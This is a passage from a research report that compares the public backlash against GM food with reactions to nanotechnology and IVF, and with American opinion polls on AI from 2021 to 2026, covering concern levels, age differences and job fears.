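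Gaskell and colleagues' model allows a rough comparison of these explanations. With the other factors held constant, going from the lowest to the highest score on perceived benefit raises predicted support by about 1.0 on the four-point scale. The same change in perceived risk lowers it by about 0.6, and the same change in trust raises it by about 0.4. Getting all ten quiz questions right instead of none raises it by about 0.2. Trust and knowledge probably matter somewhat more than these figures, because they also affect whether people see risks and benefits.

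BSE can't explain which European countries became most hostile to GM food. The great majority of cases were in Britain, yet the British were no more opposed to GM food than the average European. Among people who had taken a side, 81% were opposed in Greece and 70% in Austria, where nobody had yet found an infected cow. Only 45% were opposed in Portugal, which had one of the worst outbreaks outside Britain. News of BSE crossed borders, though, so it may have made people everywhere more suspicious of officials who called food safe.

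*The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* attributes the split over GM food largely to recent changes in European politics. A cautious European culture can't fully explain the split, because the United States was often stricter than Europe about health and environmental risks from the 1960s to the mid-1980s.

Campaigns help explain differences within Europe. Greece was among the countries more favourable to biotechnology in 1996 but was the least favourable in 1999. Gaskell suggests that an intensive national campaign that led to supermarket boycotts may have been the reason. In Germany, where the government was promoting the industry and relaxing some rules, opinion improved relative to other countries.

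Supermarkets gave campaigners a way to succeed without persuading most of the public. Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of a chain's customers would switch to a rival to avoid GM ingredients, and nobody would switch to get them. If replacing the ingredients costs less than losing those customers, the chain should replace them even if the other 95% don't care. Once one chain does this, its competitors have more to lose by waiting. Gaskell reports that British supermarkets acted mainly to protect their competitive position, not on safety grounds. Their decision then alarmed the public further. People in his focus groups thought it confirmed that they had been eating something unsafe for years.

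American shoppers had much less opportunity to refuse GM food. Their government did not require labels, and GM ingredients were soon in 70% to 80% of the food in supermarkets, according to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*. *Key Insight* takes this as proof that the American public is not anxious about GM food, but people can eat something without knowing it or approving of it. In 2018, after two decades of GM food, the Pew Research Center found that 49% of Americans thought GM foods were worse for their health than other foods, up from 39% two years earlier. These negative attitudes never led to a boycott or a ban.

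European hostility also restricted the technology in North America. In May 2004 Monsanto dropped its plans to sell a GM spring wheat. Many American and Canadian farmers had feared they could not sell it in Europe and Japan (Financial Times, *Perceptions of Food That Are an Ocean Apart*, 2004).

### Harrison's account of the protests

Charlie Harrison studied the GM protests for lessons that AI protesters might use, reading the historical literature and surveying six expert historians. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests himself. He argued that the GM campaigners succeeded because several conditions coincided in the late 1990s, and that protest alone would not have been enough.

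Many Europeans already disliked GM food. In 1996, opponents made up 46% of people with an opinion in France and 51% in Greece, two of the five countries that later blocked approvals. BSE, the soybean shipments and Dolly then brought a surge of news coverage. Harrison calls these "trigger events" and stresses that such an event need not have any logical connection with the technology or show that it is harmful. He thinks the negative tone of the coverage changed people's minds more than its volume did.

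The protests were small. Harrison found no demonstration against GM food in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. A few activists could still make the news, for example by occupying Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes. They belonged to a broad coalition of environmentalists, consumer groups, religious groups and farmers. They also faced rich opponents such as Monsanto, which spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998.

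Activists also destroyed GM crops in the fields, often in secret, because they wanted to make research too expensive. Extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison attributes part of this fall to the destruction, though companies also had less reason to test crops while the EU was approving none.

Harrison emphasises political allies and the structure of the EU. Green parties were in government in several countries, and some Christian Democrats were also sympathetic. Each country could restrict GM crops by itself, so campaigners needed to win only in some of them. Companies then faced differing national rules and began to support a single European standard. But the strictest countries had enough votes to block a lenient one, so the common standard ended up close to theirs. Campaigners in the United States had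 fewer opportunities because they had to persuade centralised federal agencies.

He treats the supermarket campaigns as important but secondary. National bans had begun in 1997, before any supermarket acted. He also rejects the idea that environmentalists won by allying with farmers and companies that wanted protection from American competition. He says the farmers who opposed GM crops had other important motives.

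The polls partly support Harrison. In four of the five countries that blocked approvals, at least 65% of the decided public opposed GM food in 1999, and in the fifth, Italy, 51% did. In the Netherlands and Spain, which did not join them, 30% or less were opposed. But the interviews took place late in 1999, after the five governments had announced their position, so people may have been following their governments. Koopmans and Duyvendak raised the same problem about nuclear power. The bigger weakness is that Harrison studied only one case, a success, which can't show how often his conditions occur together without producing a backlash.

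### How much of the backlash has lasted

Support for GM food recovered somewhat after 1999. By 2002 it had risen in most EU countries, though not in Italy, France or the Netherlands, Scoop reported. But most Europeans still did not support it.

The 2010 survey allows a better test of whether distrust was the main cause. In *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010*, Gaskell, Stares and colleagues (2010) surveyed people in 32 countries and found that the crisis of confidence in technology and regulation that followed BSE no longer dominated, but that views about GM food were still entrenched. If distrust had been sustaining the hostility, the hostility should have faded as confidence returned. Perhaps BSE helped to start the backlash and something else, such as the lack of benefits or a settled habit of avoiding GM food, kept it going.

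The campaign group GMWatch reports in *Eurobarometer* that 70% of people in that survey called GM food fundamentally unnatural and 59% thought it unsafe for their family's health. In their review of attitude research, Rowe and Watermeyer find that opposition persisted for at least 20 years, alongside a lot of ambivalence, but warn that there are too few long-running studies to say much about change. The issue does seem to have become less salient. In a 2019 Eurobarometer, people could pick several worries about food from a list, and only about a quarter picked GM ingredients, fewer than picked pesticide residues or additives.

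The EU imports tens of millions of tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, most of it GM, largely to feed pigs, poultry and cattle. EU law requires labels on GM feed and on food made from GM crops, but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed. The backlash kept GM crops out of most European fields and GM ingredients off most shop labels, but GM crops still enter the food chain through animal feed.

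Getting a GM crop approved in the EU takes many years and often costs tens of millions of euros, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026). In effect, only large multinationals can afford this. Many of the campaigners who won these strict rules had set out to fight companies like Monsanto, but the rules protect those companies from smaller competitors.

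The EU has recently relaxed its rules for gene editing, a newer technology that can make small, precise changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the GM rules. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026. They entered into force in July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, according to the European Commission. Until then the GM rules still cover gene-edited plants.

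The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law will treat them like ordinary plants. Category 2 covers all the others, which stay under the GM rules. Older GM crops with genes from unrelated species also stay under the GM rules, because lawmakers saw no sign that those rules needed changing. Gene-edited plants designed to tolerate a weedkiller or make a known insecticide, the traits American farmers adopted quickly in the 1990s, cannot be in category 1. The European Parliament notes that organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

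The Commission argued for the new law on the grounds that the old rules suited these techniques badly and held back useful products, so the law does not prove that the public has changed its mind. Campaigners still dispute the details. In September 2026, Robinson and Antoniou argued in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* that the criteria for category 1 are inadequate.

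Food from category 1 plants will not need a GM label, and laboratories often cannot distinguish these plants from conventionally bred ones. Gene-edited food will therefore be harder for shoppers to avoid than GM food was in 1999, and a supermarket that promises to exclude it will have to rely on its suppliers' records.

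## Nanotechnology and IVF: feared backlashes that did not come or did not last

While European shops were still clearing GM ingredients from their shelves, scientists working in nanotechnology began to fear that the public would turn on them next. Nanotechnology means making and using materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, where substances can behave differently than they do in larger pieces. Gold, for example, is inert in a wedding ring but highly reactive in tiny clusters of atoms. American government funding for the field rose from $270 million in 2000 to nearly $1 billion planned for 2005, according to Science's *Nanotech Grows Up*, and officials expected an industry worth $1 trillion by 2012.

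### The next GM

The better-known fear about nanotechnology was "grey goo", in which tiny machines copy themselves out of control. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that molecule-sized machines might one day build things atom by atom. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in 2000 that a simple laboratory accident could start such machines copying themselves uncontrollably. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) described swarms of tiny robots hunting people. Most nanoscientists thought such machines were impossible or decades away.

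The other fear was about particles that companies were already putting into products such as sunscreen. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that had helped lead the fight against GM crops, called for a moratorium on nanotechnology research until there were safety rules. It warned of a health crisis like the one caused by asbestos (ETC Group, 2003). Toxicologists were finding some grounds for concern. The journal Science reported that carbon particles called buckyballs had damaged brain cell membranes in fish, and that carbon nanotubes had injured the lungs of rats and killed some of them.

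In spring 2003, newspapers focused on grey goo and reported that Prince Charles was afraid of it, though he told The Independent that he had never used the expression. His concerns had apparently come from an ETC Group report. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) points out that only 4 of that report's 80 pages were about molecular machines.

Scientists and officials feared that nanotechnology would face a backlash like the one against GM food. In April 2003 the chemist Vicki Colvin told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives that mishandled concerns could turn "wow" into "yuck" and then into bankruptcy. She said the GM food industry had discovered this, although most American soybeans were GM by then. Physics World's *Nano threats and challenges* (2003) called a rejection like that of GM food the "nightmare scenario" for scientists. Julia Moore of the National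 Science Foundation, which funds American research, saw a danger of "another Frankenfood controversy". According to Pincock's *Avoiding a nanotech backlash*, James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis of the British think tank Demos argued that companies had not learned the lessons of GM.

In his 2006 paper *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists*, the Dutch scholar Arie Rip treats the prediction as a folk theory, a generalisation that people in a field share and act on without testing it. Rip thought that "wow-to-yuck" misdescribed even the history of GM food, and that it wrongly assumed the public was fickle. *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on Soft Machines, summarises Rip's diagnosis as "nanophobia-phobia". Nanotechnologists were afraid of a level of public fear far above what surveys were measuring. Many of them worried, for instance, that a film of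 *Prey* would set off a major backlash.

People who believed the theory could also benefit from it. Colvin, who ran a research centre on nanotechnology and the environment, asked Congress to spend 5% of nanotechnology research money on the technology's social, ethical and environmental effects. She cited the Human Genome Project as a precedent, because it had set aside 3% to 5% of its budget for such questions and had met little opposition. Her warning, like Al-Khalili's later one about AI, was conditional, so the calm that followed does not show that she was wrong.

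### Asking the public first

Britain tried to prevent a repeat of the GM controversy by consulting people about nanotechnology before there was much to object to. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, called for public debate and urgent research on the safety of nanoparticles. The government then funded experiments in "upstream engagement", which means asking the public about a technology while researchers can still change direction.

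*Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) reviewed six British projects that gathered public views on nanotechnology. One was a citizens' jury that met in Halifax over eight evenings in 2005 to question scientists, companies and campaigners. Participants were excited about medical and energy uses but worried about the safety of some particles and about who would control the technology. The reviewers found it hard to connect these views to any decision.

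A public consultation in 2008 did affect a British research council's decision about which medical uses of nanotechnology to fund. The council held workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea, with 22 members of the public in each city. Participants liked early diagnosis of disease and more precisely targeted drugs. They were uneasy about devices that would diagnose a condition and release the treatment themselves, because patients would lose control. The council's advisers recommended the two uses that participants had liked best, Jones reports in Soft Machines' *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*.

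Activists in Grenoble, France, had opposed the city's new nanotechnology complex since 2004, mainly because officials had committed large sums to it without public debate. When a national commission scheduled 17 public meetings on nanotechnology across the country in 2009 and 2010, activists disrupted them so persistently that the organisers had to cancel debates in five cities. But the protesters were a small group, and French interest in the subject faded over the following years.

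### What people thought of it

In a British poll from early 2004, months after the headlines about Prince Charles, only 29% said they had heard of nanotechnology, and 19% could offer any definition, right or wrong. Times Higher Education's *UK public opinion survey reveals nanotechnology's small profile* (2004) adds that 68% of those who gave a definition, or about 13% of everyone polled, expected it to make things better.

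In 2009 researchers pooled the existing surveys and found that about half of the public had at least some familiarity with nanotechnology. People who saw more benefit than risk outnumbered those who saw more risk by three to one, but 44% were unsure, so at most about 14% thought the risks were greater. Terre Satterfield, who led the analysis, still thought a backlash was possible, saying in *Public attitudes to nanotechnology* (2009) that "judgments could go either way."

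Public attitudes to nanotechnology stayed favourable for at least another decade. *From Bio to Nano*, a paper from the mid-2000s, suggested that nanotechnology was then roughly where biotechnology had been in the late 1970s or early 1980s. The backlash against GM food came 15 to 20 years after that stage, so a forecaster who trusted the comparison would have expected trouble from about 2020. That year, *Understanding public perception of nanomaterials and their safety in the EU* (Tengler, Hamanová and colleagues, 2020) reported on a survey for the European Chemicals Agency. Awareness was still low, though rising, and people thought nanomaterials less risky than other modern technologies, according to CosmeticOBS's *What do EU citizens think about nanomaterials?*. When asked, however, 87% wanted to know whether a product contained nanomaterials, according to National Law Review.

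### Why nobody revolted

The obvious explanation for the lack of a backlash against nanotechnology is that few people had heard of it. But people who had heard of it tended to like it more than those who had not, which obscurity alone doesn't explain. Some commentators concluded that everyone would come to accept nanotechnology as they learned about it, which is a mild form of the claim that hostility to new technology passes.

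An experiment with 1,850 people suggests that polls linking familiarity with nanotechnology to support for it had been misread. When the Cultural Cognition Project gave participants balanced information about nanotechnology, their opinions polarised according to how they already felt about technological risk, rather than becoming more positive overall. People who were enthusiastic about technology were also more likely to have already heard of nanotechnology, so their enthusiasm explained their familiarity rather than the other way round. If nanotechnology had stayed on the front pages, some of the undecided would probably have turned against it.

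Nanotechnology also lacked a single product that people could refuse. Chips, hard drives, traffic lights and sunscreens all used it, and Science described it as more of a tool kit than a discipline. Physics World had expected this to make things worse, because the public would not distinguish between types of nanotechnology and one dangerous particle might discredit them all. In France, however, the label fell out of use, and researchers carried on under names like photonics. When the EU banned the food colouring titanium dioxide in 2022, partly because of concerns about its nanoparticles, the ban did not lead to a revolt against nanotechnology. But being hard to notice protects a technology only until people learn it is there. GM soya was also hidden inside other products, and shoppers were angrier once they found out.

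Early engagement is a weaker explanation. Making Science Public's *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies* (2018) observes that the expected outcry never came "despite of (or because of)" the engagement, without settling which. The 2008 workshops involved 88 people, far too few to have calmed the public across a country. Engagement may have worked indirectly, by making scientists more careful about what they promised, but the French public also became calm, even though the engagement programme there had collapsed.

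The absence of harm may explain why nanotechnology met no lasting backlash, but it does not always prevent one. Grey goo never appeared, and neither did an epidemic like the one asbestos caused. British supermarkets, however, removed GM food even though nobody had shown that it harmed anyone.

Nanotechnology emerged under many of the conditions that Harrison thought had helped campaigners against GM food, including alarming news stories, experienced activists and a public that had recently lived through the BSE scandal. But many Europeans had disliked GM food from early on and saw no benefit in it, whereas most people with an opinion on nanotechnology expected benefits. Low public attention and visible benefits together seem to best explain why nanotechnology did not meet a similar backlash, although surveys taken at different times about different technologies cannot prove this.

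The lack of a backlash against nanotechnology is clear evidence against the view that powerful new technologies normally provoke a GM-style reaction. It is weaker evidence against the recurrence claim, which allows exceptions. Someone could also argue that nanotechnology was never one technology, or that it was too obscure to be a fair test. The case does not support the passing claim, because there was never much public hostility to fade.

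### IVF before and after the first birth

Most Americans had heard of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) when they accepted it, so obscurity cannot explain their acceptance. In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in a woman's womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England on 25 July 1978, and her birth made news around the world. When Gallup interviewed 2,684 Americans less than two weeks later, 93% had heard about her. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 60% favoured the procedure and 28% opposed it, while 53% said they would use it themselves if they wanted a child and could not have one otherwise.

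People often say that IVF horrified the public until a healthy baby was born, and that horror then turned into approval almost overnight. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans said that producing test-tube babies was "against God's will". During the 1970s the federal government stopped funding IVF research, and Congress considered banning it.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* rejects this account. It says the first reaction to Brown's birth was joy, and accuses people who face public opposition to cloning and "designer babies" of rewriting the history. The Center campaigns against such uses of genetics, so it has an interest in keeping IVF from becoming a precedent for accepting them. But The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?*, which uses IVF to argue that fears of medical technology can fade, agrees that the hostile press coverage and the anti-abortion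 groups did not represent public opinion in 1978.

The two polls cannot settle the dispute because their questions differed. Harris asked about God's will. Gallup asked whether people opposed IVF because it was "not natural" or favoured it because it would let otherwise childless couples have a child, so its question included the benefit. Some people might have agreed with both the religious objection and the sympathetic answer. The polls were also nine years apart, and in that time the Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide and American attitudes to sex and reproduction changed in many ways.

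Brown's birth probably did change some minds about safety. Doctors had debated whether handling an egg in the laboratory would lead to abnormal babies, and a healthy child was evidence that it need not. By 2003 more than a million other children had been born through IVF. The change in opinion after her birth is easier to track in Australia, where the same researchers asked about IVF for infertile married couples over two decades. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that support rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001. Familiarity may have produced the rise, but most Australians already approved of IVF in 1981, when the country's first IVF babies had only just been born.

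### The objections that survive

The birth of a healthy baby could ease doubts about the safety of IVF but could not settle the moral objections. In 1978 the general secretary of the American Catholic bishops' conference said that being able to alter conception did not give science the moral right to do so. The Church still objects. Its catechism, as Beliefnet quotes it, says that IVF puts the embryo's life and identity in the power of doctors and biologists.

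Other opponents are more concerned about the embryos clinics discard. In May 2024, 82% of Americans told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable and 10% that it was wrong. Of the practices Gallup asked about, only birth control had higher approval. Even among weekly churchgoers, 63% found IVF acceptable, according to Illinois Baptist. But only 49% of Americans accepted destroying frozen embryos created through IVF, and 43% thought it was wrong.

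The British anti-abortion group SPUC takes this as evidence that people approve of IVF because they don't know what it involves. SPUC's *IVF acceptable only because public isn’t aware of human price tag* also notes that Gallup's annual values survey had never asked about IVF before, so there is no unbroken American trend. Since 82% and 43% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of respondents must have given both answers. Some of them may not have known that clinics destroy embryos. Others may have known and objected to how clinics carry out IVF without rejecting IVF itself.

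Restrictions have not followed public opinion closely. American clinics grew on private money, while limits on federal funding for embryo research persisted through decades of majority approval. In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos counted as children under a state wrongful-death law, and several clinics stopped treatment. Opponents could not have won that result by popular vote. Within three weeks, Alabama's strongly anti-abortion legislature passed a law protecting IVF providers. Baptist News Global describes the national argument that followed the ruling.

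IVF can be evidence against the claim that new technologies regularly provoke backlashes, or evidence for the claim that backlashes pass, but not both. If most Americans were hostile to IVF before the first IVF birth in 1978, their hostility passed quickly, whether or not it amounted to a backlash. If most were ready to accept IVF as soon as it worked, there was no backlash. The polls fit the second account slightly better, but nobody seems to have asked the same question before and after the birth.

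IVF is also an easy case, because it put nobody out of work and couples who disliked it did not have to use it. People could see its benefit, a baby, on the front page. The main exception is for those who believe that an embryo is a person, because in their view IVF harms someone who never agreed to it. After more than four decades, most of the remaining opposition comes from this group.

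## American opinion of AI, 2021–2026

Pollsters asked Americans the same question about AI before and after it became famous, which they did not do for IVF. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked random samples of adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. AI became far more capable over those years, so if hostility rises with capability, the share who are more concerned than excited should have grown.

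Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the percentage of respondents in each survey who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
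| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then hardly changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about two weeks before Pew's interviews for that year, so the release had little effect at first. The rise came over the following months, when chatbots were constantly in the news and leading scientists signed a statement warning of human extinction from AI.

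Many of the newly worried had probably heard about chatbots without using one. In 2023, only 18% of adults said they had used ChatGPT. Concern also rose slightly more among people over 50 than among younger adults, who use ChatGPT more.

The 2021 figure calls for slight caution because, as Roser notes, Pew began that year's question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". But this wording cannot have caused the jump, which came after 2022.

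### Younger and older adults

Total concern stayed flat after 2023, but it changed considerably in two age groups. It rose from 42% to 55% among people under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. People under 30 make up about 20% of American adults and those aged 50 to 64 about 23%, so the rise added about 2.6 points to the total (0.20 × 13) and the fall subtracted about 2.8 (0.23 × 12).

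Aging would account for only 2 or 3 points of the 12-point drop in the 50–64 group's figure. Between 2023 and 2026, about a fifth of the group turned 65, and people in their late forties, who were slightly less worried, replaced them.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, shows that the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Among all adults, the share was almost the same in both years, at 40% and 39%. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen from about 42% to 37%.

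The results for older adults therefore give some support to the claim that hostility passes with familiarity, but young adults use AI more than their elders and have become more hostile. Neither survey followed the same individuals from 2023 to 2026, so the fall among people aged 50 to 64 may have other causes, possibly including party affiliation. Republicans became less worried relative to Democrats over the same years, and Americans in their fifties are more likely to be Republican than Americans in their twenties.

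### Why the polls disagree

In Gallup's polls, the share of respondents saying AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University's figure for more harm than good rose more steeply, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Pew's figure rose only 2 points between its 2025 and 2026 surveys, which is within the margin of error.

Part of the disagreement comes from different starting dates. Quinnipiac first asked its question in 2025, when Gallup's figure was at its low. Gallup's last two surveys also show hostility rising fast, but its latest figure is about the same as its first.

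The questions also measure different things. Pew asks whether concern outweighs excitement. A person who was mildly worried in 2023 and is frightened in 2026 gives the same answer both times, so the question can't detect growing worry among people who were already more concerned than excited. Gallup asks about harm to society, and the same person's answer to that might well have changed. Quinnipiac asks about the respondent's own daily life.

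The results also depend on which answers a poll offers. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. That group had shrunk over the past year, so some of the people who moved to "more harm" came from it. Quinnipiac offers no middle answer, and some of its rise came from people who had previously given no opinion. Quinnipiac also telephones a new random sample each time, whereas Pew and Gallup draw on standing panels. Chance differences in who answers may therefore make Quinnipiac's results vary more, though chance is unlikely to explain all of an 11-point rise.

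A fourth survey asked mostly the same people twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February and March 2026, 42% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, compared with 39% in June and July. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both rounds, the change was too small to distinguish from zero, but their opposition to local data centres rose sharply.

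The polls consistently show that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, and that young adults have become much more hostile. They differ on whether the country as a whole turned further against AI after mid-2025. Pew's findings on this may be changing. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that more people now worry that AI is moving too fast, and that young adults are driving a rise in concern about its effects on the environment and education.

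### Capability rose much faster than hostility

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a test of very hard questions from many academic disciplines. The best AI system at the time scored 8%. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Pew's measure of concern about AI rose from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026.

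The comparison is imperfect because Claude Fable 5.2 could use software tools during the test, and its score came five months after Pew's last interviews in the series. But the test score rose 66 points while Pew's measure rose 2, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each increase in capability makes people more hostile.

None of the survey series shows hostility rising steadily with AI capability over the whole period. Gallup and Quinnipiac offer some support for a link, because both found hostility rising after spring 2025. But AI systems also improved rapidly between 2023 and 2025, when Gallup's measure of hostility fell by 9 points. The concern Pew measured rose in 2023 and then leveled off.

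People can react only to the capabilities they know about, and most Americans seem to have noticed little of AI's improvement. In 2023 and 2026, Gallup asked whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. In 2026 Americans still rated AI below people on every task that both surveys covered. The share saying AI did worse fell by 7 percentage points for driving a car, 6 for financial advice and 5 for medical advice. Most of the people who changed their minds about these three tasks now think AI is about as good as a person. The share rating AI better than people grew only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%.

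So AI became much more capable, but people thought it had improved only slightly. This partly defends the timing claim. If people become hostile when they think AI has become more capable, the small change in their beliefs would explain why Gallup's measure of hostility was about the same in 2026 as in 2023. Two surveys are too few to test this properly, and the beliefs Gallup measured don't explain why hostility fell and rose again in between.

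Other answers suggest that people know AI is advancing quickly but do not think it works well. In March 2026, 51% told Quinnipiac that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower. Just 21% trusted the information it produced most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier. The share who felt that AI affected their daily lives a lot or somewhat had also changed little, at 50%. Hostility in Quinnipiac's polls still rose by 11 points over that year.

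Knowing more about AI does not reliably make people more hostile to it. Among Americans who told Quinnipiac that they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned and 12% were very excited, compared with 31% and 3% of those who knew hardly anything. AI experts are much more optimistic than the public. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that 76% of the experts Pew surveyed expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected harm. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm and a third were unsure. The experts work in the field, as Yam pointed out, so they have other reasons to be hopeful.

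### What people are afraid of

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found a rise from 73% to 79% in the past year, and Quinnipiac's figure rose from 56% to 70%. White-collar and blue-collar workers gave Quinnipiac nearly the same answers.

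Americans are much less worried about their own jobs. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21%. In Annenberg's survey, 29% of all adults were worried about losing a job or having their hours cut, 41% were not worried and 30% were not working. This means about 41% of working adults were worried (29 / 70). Annenberg's figure may be higher because its question included reduced hours as well as job loss.

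Annenberg also asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on particular parts of life over the next ten years. It asked some of these questions in early spring and others in summer.

| Area | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% |
| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% |
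| Household utility costs | 38% | 14% |
| Medical research | 16% | 57% |

Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected AI to have a positive effect than a negative one. Fewer people worried about utility bills than about privacy or jobs, but 26% had no view on them, and 53% of under-30s expected AI to make bills worse.

Few Americans mention jobs when they explain the risks of AI in their own words, although large majorities expect job losses when asked about them directly. In 2025 Pew asked the 57% of Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. Of these, 27% wrote about AI weakening human abilities and relationships. One teacher, for example, feared that children would no longer learn to struggle with problems for themselves. Others wrote about inaccurate information (18%), losing control of AI (17%), misuse (11%) and jobs (9%). About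 one adult in twenty therefore brought up job losses unprompted (0.57 × 0.09 = 5%).

Yam was struck by how many respondents mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer turns on a spaceship's crew. Miller had predicted that decades of such films would leave the public ready to turn against AI. These answers show that people use the films to describe their fear, but not that the films caused it.

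In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

### Are young workers right to worry?

Young adults have quickly become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup found a rise from 62% to 75% in one year. In a Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Generation Z (people born in 1997 or later) expected the same.

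There is some evidence that AI is already reducing employment among young people. Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. As the title indicates, the gap is in particular occupations and is not a general collapse in youth employment. If, hypothetically, a fifth of young workers held such jobs, the gap would equal about 4% of all youth employment.

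Studies in other countries give weaker support. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reports that since late 2022 French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI, but finds no discernible fall in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers also hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can hardly do, which suggests a weaker economy was part of the cause.

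The American comparison with peers should remove the effect of a slump that hit all young workers equally, but not one that hit exposed occupations harder for some other reason, such as software companies cutting back after hiring too many people. The most defensible reading is that AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but nobody knows how much of their difficulty it caused.

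That reading fits a puzzle in the polls. Under-30s are among the most pessimistic about jobs in general, but in Annenberg's spring survey only about a third of those with work worried about losing it or having their hours cut, compared with almost half of workers aged 30 to 49. A young person may feel fairly secure in a current job and still expect the next one, or a first proper career job, to be harder to get. (Annenberg interviewed only 222 people under 30, so the exact gap is uncertain.)

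Fears about jobs probably don't fully explain young people's hostility. Concern among under-30s rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023, but it rose 16 points among people aged 65 and over, most of whom had no job to lose. Young people also have many fears unrelated to work. In Annenberg's summer survey, 67% of under-30s expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of people over 65, and half expected it to harm education. In Gallup's survey, the share of under-30s who did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

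### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Leaders of several AI companies were also calling for a slowdown. If alarming news from insiders makes people hostile to AI, polls from late September should show more hostility.

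Quinnipiac provides the cleanest comparison because it asked the same question in March and September. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives went from 55% to 53%, so the warnings had not visibly changed overall opinion. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey from 24 to 28 September in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. When Gottfried and colleagues asked a similar question in February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. The February question offered "not sure" as an answer, so the two results are less comparable than they look.

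Other polls from September suggest a larger shift in opinion. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid rise in concern, but YouGov recruits from an opt-in panel, and it had already found in May that pessimists outnumbered optimists by two to one. The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026) reports a CNN poll in which three-quarters of Americans said the growth of AI left them more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited. This is far above Pew's 52%, but Pew's respondents could also say that they felt both equally, so the difference does not show a rise.

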